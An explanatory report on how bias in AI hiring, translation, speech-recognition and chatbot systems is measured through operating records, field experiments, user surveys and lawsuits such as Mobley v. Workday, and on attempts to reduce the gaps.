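Unlike the experts who write most legal tests for language models, people without lawyers often leave out relevant facts and include irrelevant ones. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), no study had yet used controlled changes to measure how such writing affects models across several areas of law. In the medical experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, dramatic wording and typing errors changed the models' advice, which suggests that the effect is worth testing in law.

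### Legal translation

The quality of a legal translation can depend on its direction. Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025, *SwiLTra-Bench*) tested how well models translate Swiss laws, court summaries and press releases. The best models translated about equally well between German, French and Italian. They also translated well from Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people in Switzerland speak, but every model did worse translating into it. Only 51 of the 5,206 laws in the training set had a Romansh version.

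With a gap like this, a model may translate a person's statement for a court more reliably than it translates the court's reply. Most Romansh speakers can read the reply in German instead, but a Pashto speaker in an asylum case often has no other version they can read. An error in either direction can affect the asylum claim.

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Gemini on legal tasks in several languages. The models tended to perform better in languages whose grammar is closer to that of English. Those languages may also have more text online, so the correlation does not establish that grammar is the cause.

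There is much less evidence for the languages many asylum seekers speak. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* examines models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, and the organization reports that mistranslations have contributed to asylum refusals. The National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts, warns that there is little data on how reliable machine translation is in legal settings, and that the few studies suggest it is unreliable.

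Some courts have adopted the technology anyway. In August 2026, 35 organizations asked California's courts to suspend automated translation, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles (2026). California Rural Legal Assistance, which helped lead the request, says court records show serious errors by a translation app. To judge whether the app leaves people worse off, the courts would need to compare its errors in each language with those of human interpreters, and with what happens when no interpreter is available.

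## Records from systems in use

Operating records are the inputs, outputs and decisions that a system leaves behind in ordinary use. A researcher who wants to know how often a court's translation app fails Pashto speakers can write test sentences or examine what the app produced for Pashto speakers who came to court. Because the records come from real users, the researcher doesn't have to guess whether test questions resemble what people ask. The records may also include outcomes, such as who got an interview, and they show how many people were affected, such as whether a biased hiring screener handled 200 applicants or two million.

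Records are weaker evidence about causes than paired tests are. A paired test changes only the name, but in an employer's files Black and white applicants may also differ in experience, location and the jobs they applied for. A gap between the two groups' outcomes may come from the software, those differences or both.

### Why outsiders rarely see the records

Employers, hospitals and software companies hold these records and have reasons to keep them private. The records contain personal information and trade secrets, and an employer that calculates its selection rates by race may create evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

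For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained rare access to data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. Their agreement let pymetrics review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block the findings. The researchers had to delete the data when the agreement ended and could not pass it on, so nobody else can check the results without a new agreement. They worry that publishing unfavorable findings will make other companies less willing to share data.

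### Four million applications to one screening company

The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from other players chosen at random. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

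Because the models scored game play rather than language, the study is evidence of what can be learned from operating records but not of how language models treat applicants.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, and the company's researchers had reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a position failed the four-fifths test and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

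| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Black applicants submitted about 40,000 applications to the positions with adverse impact on them. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed, or about 29%. Adverse impact by sex was rarer, affecting women at 17 positions and men at one.

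The method exaggerates some gaps because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and in a small pool that group may have done best partly by luck. But the same method flagged fewer than 1% of positions for Hispanic applicants, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the results for Black applicants.

Adverse impact does not establish that a model was unfair or illegal. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not test whether the scores predicted it. They also didn't know whom the employers hired. They treated a missing recommendation as a likely rejection because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for a recruiter to read.

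### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling results across positions can hide a gap between groups. If selection rates are equal for most positions, they dilute the gaps in the few where they aren't. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a company that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal selection rates overall.

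Pooling can even hide a gap that exists at every position. In this invented example, both jobs fail the four-fifths test:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.96 |

The gap almost disappears in the total because most Black applicants chose job A, which accepts a larger share of applicants from both groups. Conversely, if Black applicants mostly chose the more selective job, the total could show a gap even though each job treated the groups equally.

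If auditors analyze each position separately, they may have too little data to detect even a large gap in a position with few applicants. They can report both separate and pooled results, but a pooled figure alone is weak evidence about any one employer. New York City's guidance on published audits nevertheless appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers.

### Rejection by every employer

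The records also link the same person's applications to different employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if each decision were independent, the figure would be roughly 0.418⁴, or 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with roughly 0.02% by the same calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers about 36,000 people.

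Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in many applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant rejected by one of these models would receive the same score at any other employer that used it.

Some applicants would be rejected repeatedly under any consistent system, because weaker applicants do worse everywhere. To find out whether the amount of repeated rejection was normal, Bommasani and colleagues looked at the experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to large companies. The number of fictitious applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But these applicants were designed to be equally qualified, while real applicants differ in ability, so the comparison can't establish how much of the repeated rejection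 came from sharing a vendor.

The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. When the researchers simulated applications to jobs similar to those people had chosen, an applicant had to apply for 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. This repeated rejection need not follow race or sex, and when it doesn't, discrimination law may offer the applicant no remedy.

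### ChatGPT requests replayed with different names

OpenAI holds far more records of conversations with language models than any outside researcher. In October 2024, its researchers published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name. They took 1.1 million English requests that paying users had sent by early January 2024 and gave each one to OpenAI's models again, with names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. At the time, ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats.

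Another model, GPT-4o, rated the answers, and its ratings showed no significant difference in quality by sex or race. GPT-4o was also used to check the answers for harmful stereotypes. For example, "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If users asked for ideas for ECE projects, a model that gave teaching ideas to women and engineering ideas to men would be following a stereotype. But a model that chose at random would also produce that combination a quarter of the time, and the opposite combination equally often. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of opposite cases from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero for a model whose answers don't depend on the user's name.

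On a random sample of requests, the net rate for sex was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher when users asked for a story, at above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the newer models. In the tasks the researchers checked, the rate was 3 to 12 times as high before the last stage of post-training as after it. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found more biased word associations after post-training. The studies measured different things, and biased word associations may seldom affect an ordinary chat.

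The result for race is less certain. For sex, GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.86). The correlation was weaker for comparisons of white names with Asian (0.75), Black (0.67) and Hispanic names (0.34). A low rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's poor detection of them.

The experiment changed the names attached to real requests; it did not compare how ChatGPT answered real women and men, or real Black and white users. Because the wording of each request stayed the same, the method could not detect worse answers to people who write in a dialect or in second-language English. The researchers also used only the first message of each chat and could not tell whether any difference in the answers affected someone's life.

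OpenAI has since replaced the models in the study, but it still uses a version of the test. In its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes more than 600 requests chosen because an older model had often answered them with stereotypes. The test compares only male and female names. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use, because it considers the requests about ten times as difficult as normal ones. The test can help OpenAI notice when a new model is worse than the last one. It is much less informative about users than the 2024 study, because it leaves out race and the quality of answers, and the estimate depends on the division by ten.

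### Field experiments with AI interviewers

Field experiments randomly assign real applicants, so researchers can measure how a new procedure affects actual hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested an AI agent that interviews people by voice. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions used it to fill entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The main comparison covers 53,660 applications randomly assigned to an AI or a human interviewer (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Human recruiters judged all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

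According to an earlier summary in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more job-relevant information.

These are averages over all applicants, so a smaller group, such as people who stammer, could have done worse even though the average improved. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that applicants reported half as much gender discrimination with the AI as with human interviewers. These reports cover only the discrimination that applicants noticed. An applicant can easily notice a rude remark, but she can't tell whether a recruiter scored her lower than a man who gave the same answers.

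Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, report results by sex and race for a different kind of interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without a live interviewer. They advertised three types of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live video interview or no interview. In the group without an interview, 85% continued by confirming their interest. In the live-interview group, 68% completed the interview, compared with 40% in the recorded-interview group.

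Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. The difference between this gap and the one in the group that had no interview narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The researchers found no similar pattern by race. Telling applicants that AI would judge the recording made no significant difference, so the format seems to have deterred people more than the use of AI did.

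A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool used a language model to analyze transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, and the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower, though that second gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078). The tool also scored Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants 0.19 standard deviations higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. Shortlists based on the tool's scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more under-represented minorities.

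The disagreement could mean that the recruiters underrated women or that the tool overrated them. Avery and colleagues checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, had left unemployment or held a senior role. This supports the tool, although those outcomes also depend on other employers' decisions, which may be biased.

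An auditor who saw only the tool's scores would have missed the women who left before the interview. Dropout can be much larger than the gaps in scores. In another field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants for technology jobs completed an AI interview. An audit should therefore start with everyone invited to interview.

### Inspections and interviews inside organizations

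The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names or applications instead of asking. The regulator considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias and made almost 300 recommendations to the companies. The audit mainly examined how the companies designed their tools and handled data, so it is better evidence of risky practices than of how many applicants missed out on interviews as a result.

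Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, studied three predictive tools that Stanford Health Care was considering, none of them a language system. The first flags unnecessary laboratory tests, the second checks heart tracings for a rare condition, and the third predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. The researchers asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers which people the tools might harm, and identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by medical condition or social circumstances.

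Standard audits might have missed these groups. Of 73 published studies of fairness in medical AI, 90% defined groups by demographic traits such as sex or race, 19% by socioeconomic factors such as insurance, and 14% by clinical factors. For a language system, the relevant group might be non-native speakers, as one developer quoted by Mahamadou and colleagues suggests for software that grades writing. Interviews can suggest which groups to check, but patients' results are needed to establish whether a tool fails them.

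### When the records don't identify the group

Most operating records contain no reliable information about race, disability or first language. Pymetrics asked applicants for their race, though some employers did not let it, and about 60% of applicants gave none. If 40% of a group's members state their race and half of those pass, the true pass rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how many of the others passed.

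The missing answers matter more if the people who leave the question blank differ from those who answer. They may differ here because pymetrics collected this information at the end of the process, when applicants may already have had a sense of how they had done. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Black applicants pass, and half of those who pass state their race but only 30% of those who fail do. The records would then contain 250 passes and 150 failures, for a pass rate of 62.5% instead of 50%. Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing answers led them to undercount the applications and positions affected. That is likely true of the totals, but the measured gap at any one position could be too large or too small.

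The available categories can also distort the result. The company's options followed US government categories, although London was the most common city in its data and many applicants lived in India. The category "Asian" combines people whom a London employer might treat quite differently. Mahamadou and colleagues cite research in which small changes to racial categories doubled the measured disparity.

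Researchers can also estimate race from names and addresses. A common method combines the share of people with a surname who belong to each group with where members of those groups live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

For example, suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a particular area. Someone with that surname in that area then has a 75% chance of being Black. An auditor who labels all such people Black will mislabel one in four of them.

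Random mistakes of this kind make a gap look smaller. If two groups of 1,000 people have pass rates of 60% and 40%, and the auditor mislabels 20% of each group as members of the other, the rates appear to be 56% and 44%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79, almost enough to pass the four-fifths test. But real mistakes are not random. The method is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas, and who may differ from other Black people in income or education. The measured gap can then be too large or too small.

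For chatbots and speech recognizers, a researcher might instead estimate a user's group from their text or voice. This identifies a way of speaking rather than a person's race or origin, so it would leave out a Black user who writes in standard English. It can also misidentify the way of speaking, as Deas and colleagues found with a classifier for African American English.

Researchers can look for uneven performance without group labels by sorting users into clusters with similar data and looking for clusters with many errors, or by measuring how a system performs on the cases it handles worst. These methods can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But in a system that takes speech, the worst cluster may consist of people with bad microphones, and the methods may miss a protected group whose members are spread across many clusters.

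A company could instead ask a random sample of users to state their group, promise to keep the answers separate from decisions about those users, and follow up with those who don't reply. A survey of 5,000 users with a high response rate can give a better estimate of an overall gap than four million records in which most people's race is missing. It would still be too small to test 1,746 positions separately.

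## What affected people report in surveys, complaints and lawsuits

Operating records seldom show what people do after a system fails them. When a voice assistant misunderstands someone, they may repeat the request several times, change their accent or give up. Researchers learn about these responses from surveys, interviews and diaries, and lawyers learn about them from clients. Many of the people they hear from already believe that a system has failed them, so their accounts are better evidence of how failures affect people than of how often failures happen.

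### The work of being understood

The most detailed accounts concern speech recognition, perhaps because users notice at once when a device gets their words wrong. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 Black Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants logged each use as it happened, answered questions and recorded short videos. Twenty-eight said they changed the way they spoke so the software would recognize their words, and 23 felt frustrated when it made errors. One participant's message came out meaning the opposite of what they intended and wasted a lot of someone else's time.

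Mengesha and colleagues accepted only participants who had experienced errors and blamed them on the way they speak. Such people are especially likely to adjust their speech, so the figure of 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for Black users in general.

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a larger and less selective sample of 215 speakers of minority dialects at four US sites between July 2023 and August 2025. Participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, and those in Tucson were mostly Native American. The Gulf Coast group included Black participants and French Creole speakers, and the Miami Beach group included Hispanic and Black people of Caribbean background. Participants could choose several answers from lists of problems and ways of coping.

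| Site | Participants | Experienced cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | Repeated themselves | Stopped using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44% | 87% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52% | 75% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 63% | 84% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72% | 84% | 80% |
| All | 215 | 53% | 83% | 50% |

At the three sites where the survey offered these options, more than 70% of participants spoke more slowly and a similar share spoke louder. Across all four sites, about a quarter imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and 22% asked someone else to operate the device. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said she automatically felt inferior because she assumed nobody had made the technology with her in mind.

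Liang and Wassink did not survey speakers of standard English, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so their results can't show how much extra work a dialect causes. Everyone in the sample used voice technology regularly, so many of those who "stopped" probably gave up on a task or a device rather than on the technology altogether. The researchers also recruited differently at each site, for example at a conference of Black engineers in Atlanta and at a university in Miami, which could explain some of the variation between sites.

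These adjustments can make a speech recognizer look more accurate than it is. If a user switches to standard English before speaking to her phone, the company may record a correct transcript but has no record of the effort she made. If she stops using the product, the company gets no more recordings from her. A company that measures errors only in recordings from current users could therefore underestimate the gap in error rates between dialects.

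*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, a study of Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information, compares the experience to switching between dialects. A patient who replaces her own description of a pain with words the device recognizes may also describe the pain less exactly.

People who want a system to understand their dialect do not necessarily want it to answer in that dialect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), a study of Black Americans' views on chatbots that write in African American English, distinguishes the two. If users complain that a chatbot misunderstands them, making it imitate how they write might not fix the problem they reported.

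### Applicants who guess how screening works

Job applicants also adapt, usually without knowing what they are adapting to. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) draws on Zoom interviews of about an hour each with 17 people, conducted between June and September 2024. Seven had jobs and ten were unemployed.

Several participants rewrote their applications to suit software they assumed employers used. One pasted job descriptions into a program that counts words, then put the most frequent words in her cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Participants also worried that software evaluated the layout of a résumé, which a blind applicant can't easily check. They learned more about these tools from friends and other blind job seekers than from official career services.

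The participants did not know why employers had turned them down. One was "pretty sure" that employers used AI, and another described being "gone in a second" for not using a certain word often enough. Four of the 17 had not applied for any job in the past year. The interviews are good evidence that applicants spend time on guesswork and find it demoralizing, but not that screeners reject blind people more often. The guesswork may help them, since Chen and Xiao found that changes in wording and layout altered many of the models' comparisons between applicants.

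Applicants can more easily tell when AI is interviewing them than when it is screening their résumés. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), applicants who had been interviewed by AI said they had expected it to be responsive, partly because they knew chatbots such as ChatGPT, and were disappointed by how rigid the interviews were. Neurodivergent applicants reported feeling excluded and described workarounds they had developed. Some applicants valued the consistency and efficiency, but many accepted the format only because they saw no better option.

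In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment, by contrast, applicants reported less gender discrimination from an AI interviewer than from human ones. Both findings can be true, because an interview format that spares most applicants a recruiter's prejudice may still work badly for a minority of them.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose platform employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has a disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 positions since 2017 at companies that used Workday's tools and been rejected each time. He inferred that software was responsible because the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

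The timing of the rejections suggests automation but not discrimination. An employer can use software to reject anyone who lacks a required license, or to hold a recruiter's decisions and send them overnight.

Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed with claims of disparate impact but rejected those of intentional discrimination, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a radio station's summary of Reuters reporting. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI may therefore reproduce past biases. They also argue that Morehouse, the historically Black college on Mobley's résumé, could have indicated his race.

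Workday disputes the claim about training and denies that its tools discriminate. It told Fortune (2025) that the tools only compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. This would be a stronger answer to a claim of disparate treatment than to one of disparate impact, because a program can disadvantage older applicants through proxies, such as the names of outdated software, without identifying anyone's age.

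On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a preliminary collective action, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and whom its tools allegedly did not recommend. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday objected that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, that employers use its features differently, and that the applicants' qualifications vary too much for one case.

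Lin answered the first objection by citing Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". On the others, she held that all members of the group shared the central question of whether the system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. But at this stage the allegations only had to be plausible, and the immediate effect of her decision was that other applicants would be notified of the lawsuit.

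On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep the results of its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to structure their tests the same way. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check those results.

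On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law, including from applicants who live elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer argue that software can treat medical leave as a proxy for poor health. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans without judging the evidence, because the plaintiff had not sought permission to add it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that Workday could not immediately appeal a ruling that allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

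On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments:

- Employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and each employer chooses which features to turn on.
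- For most of the people in the age collective, there is no evidence that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

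The last argument weakens any inference from the plaintiffs' rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features are fair, since most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at employers that turned a feature on and at employers that left it off. If older applicants passed at 80% of the younger applicants' rate with the feature on, and at 95% of it with the feature off, the feature would be a plausible cause, though employers that turn it on might differ in other ways.

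Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed, who can join them and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain.

The case is also only partly about language systems. One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and from an applicant's résumé or application, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". Because it works on text, wording could affect the rating. Another feature, Spotlight, measures how well an application fits an opening, and a third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. The complaint also refers to pymetrics, which bases its scores on games rather than language. Software can match skills in two texts without the kind of model used in chatbots, so the lawsuit provides little evidence about how current language models treat applicants.

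### A deaf applicant's video interview

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which supplied its video interviews. The applicant, whom the ACLU (2025) calls D.K., is an Indigenous deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit for several years and had received annual bonuses and positive feedback about her communication when she applied for promotion to seasonal manager.

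The complaint alleges that some spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles. D.K. had asked for captions written by a person, according to HR Dive, but the National Law Review reports that she didn't get them. The complaint also alleges that the software could not accurately convert her speech to text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). After Intuit turned her down, she received feedback advising her to "practice active listening", which she called "deeply offensive" in an account for the ACLU of Florida.

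These are allegations, and each needs different evidence. Missing subtitles would put a deaf applicant at a disadvantage even if no AI judged her answers. To show that speech recognition was why she didn't get the job, an investigator would need the recording, the transcript and the score, and would have to find out how much Intuit's managers relied on the score. D.K.'s work record helps her case because it is independent evidence of her ability. First-time applicants to a company rarely have comparable evidence.

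### Asylum claims and medical notes

Respond Crisis Translation, which provides translators for refugees, has linked machine translation errors to asylum refusals. Its staff are well placed to spot such errors, but they are more likely to see cases that have gone wrong than cases in which the software worked.

A case file can sometimes show whether a translation error affected a decision. If an official refuses a claim because two statements conflict, a qualified translator can compare the original text with the machine translation to see whether the software created the conflict. But the decision may also list other reasons, in which case a correct translation might not have changed the result.

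In medicine, the evidence that serious errors occur is stronger than the evidence that these errors have injured members of a particular group. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of software for clinical notes, cites an evaluation that found a word error rate of about 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as a wrong drug name or measurement. The review also lists mistakes with negation and with left and right, either of which could reverse an instruction.

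Those rates compare software with professional transcribers, not one group of patients with another. To trace an injury to unequal speech recognition, an investigator would need the recording, the note, the treatment and the patient's outcome. The investigator would also need evidence that the software makes such errors more often for that patient's group. When a company deletes the audio, as Nabla did, there is no recording to check the note against.

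### What a case can prove

A well-documented case can show how a harm happened, for example that software changed a pronoun and an official then relied on the changed statement. It can also show how the harm affected a particular person, which almost none of the paired tests do. But it can't show how often the same thing happens to others, or whether it happens more to one group than another.

Mobley's rejections are consistent with biased software, but they could also have happened without it. According to figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting platform in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. Among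 a million people who each applied 100 times, nearly 400 would be rejected every time, as Mobley was, even without discrimination. The real number would be higher, because applicants differ in their qualifications and in the jobs they want.

The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because it depends on how many people recognize a problem and report it. Suppose a résumé screener wrongly rejects 10,000 people and one in 1,000 complains, while a chatbot gives harmful advice to 500 people and one in ten complains. The screener produces 10 complaints and the chatbot 50, although the screener harms 20 times as many people.

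Public databases of AI incidents can also inflate counts by listing the same dispute more than once. The OECD's incident monitor lists Mobley's lawsuit at least three times, as *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* in May 2025, *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* in August 2025 and *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* in June 2026.

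### Why people seldom learn that a system affected them

Most people see only their own result, so they have nothing to compare it with. D.K. was unusual because she knew which company had supplied the interview, saw that subtitles were missing and received written feedback.

People may also blame themselves for a system's errors. Five of the 30 participants in Mengesha and colleagues' diary study attributed errors to how they had spoken, for instance to speaking too fast. A job applicant who thinks she used the wrong keywords will probably rewrite her résumé rather than consult a lawyer.

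Even an applicant who suspects the software may be unable to find out whether an employer used it. A court had to order Workday to identify the customers that used its AI features, according to People Matters, a human resources publication. People who joined the age collective must show that those features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, but employers and their software suppliers hold the records that would prove this. When the plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data, the magistrate judge ruled that the company did not control that data. Some of the other organizations the plaintiffs had asked for the data had already told them to ask Workday.

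## Attempts to reduce the gaps and how well they worked

People for whom a language system works poorly can rarely fix it themselves, so developers and the employers, hospitals and courts that use it have to. To test a fix, researchers measure the gap between groups before and after applying it. They also have to check how much accuracy or useful information is lost.

### Better data and further training

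Collecting more examples of a group's speech or writing may not be enough on its own to fix a system that learned from too few. Even with new recordings, many teams in the Speech Accessibility Project's competition failed to beat an older recognizer.

Sometimes the data is plentiful but wrong. Peña and colleagues trained the same résumé scorer twice, once on the unbiased scores in their database and once on the scores that underrated women. The table shows the top 500 candidates for both versions and for two repairs that kept the biased scores but removed information about gender. "Qualified" candidates are those who belonged on the list according to the unbiased scores.

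| Training | Women on the list | Qualified men found | Qualified women found | All qualified candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words hidden | 49.2% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, gender removed inside the model | 45.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

Replacing the biased scores with unbiased ones made the list more equal and more accurate, because the biased scorer had passed over strong women for weaker men. But an employer whose past ratings are biased rarely has unbiased ones to use instead.

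Developers can also give a finished model further training on a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on six open-weight models, training them to continue each text in its own dialect. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before this training, the models chose the African American English continuation of an African American English text only 30% to 44% of the time. Training raised that rate by 6 to 12 percentage points and lowered the matching rate for standard English by no more than about 2. Consistency improved less, with the share of tweets that got different sentiment labels in the two varieties falling by at most 5 points.

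Further training can also widen some gaps while narrowing others. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to treat the two dialect versions of a tweet more alike. Some differences in the ratings shrank, but differences grew for intelligence, articulation, aggression and rudeness, which an employer screening cover letters might care about.

### Removing signs of identity

To hide gender from their résumé scorer, Peña and colleagues first trained it on the biased scores and measured how much each word in a candidate's biography affected the result. The most influential words included "husband", "children" and "engineering". They replaced these words and the candidates' names with blanks, then retrained the scorer. Women's share of the list rose from 30.6% to 49.2%.

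The repaired scorer still found fewer qualified candidates than the one trained on unbiased scores, perhaps because a word like "engineering" reflects a person's work as well as their gender. The conditions were also favorable because the profiles were synthetic, men and women were equally qualified by design, and the researchers knew which bias they were looking for.

A chatbot can't simply delete every mention of identity, because some questions depend on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, propose a method with three steps:

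1. A program finds explicit statements of identity in the question, such as "I am a high school student". A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
2. A model rewrites the question without the irrelevant statements and answers the new version.
3. If the developer wants personalized answers, a model adapts the style to the user. It then checks that the meaning has not changed, and if it has, the user gets the neutral answer.

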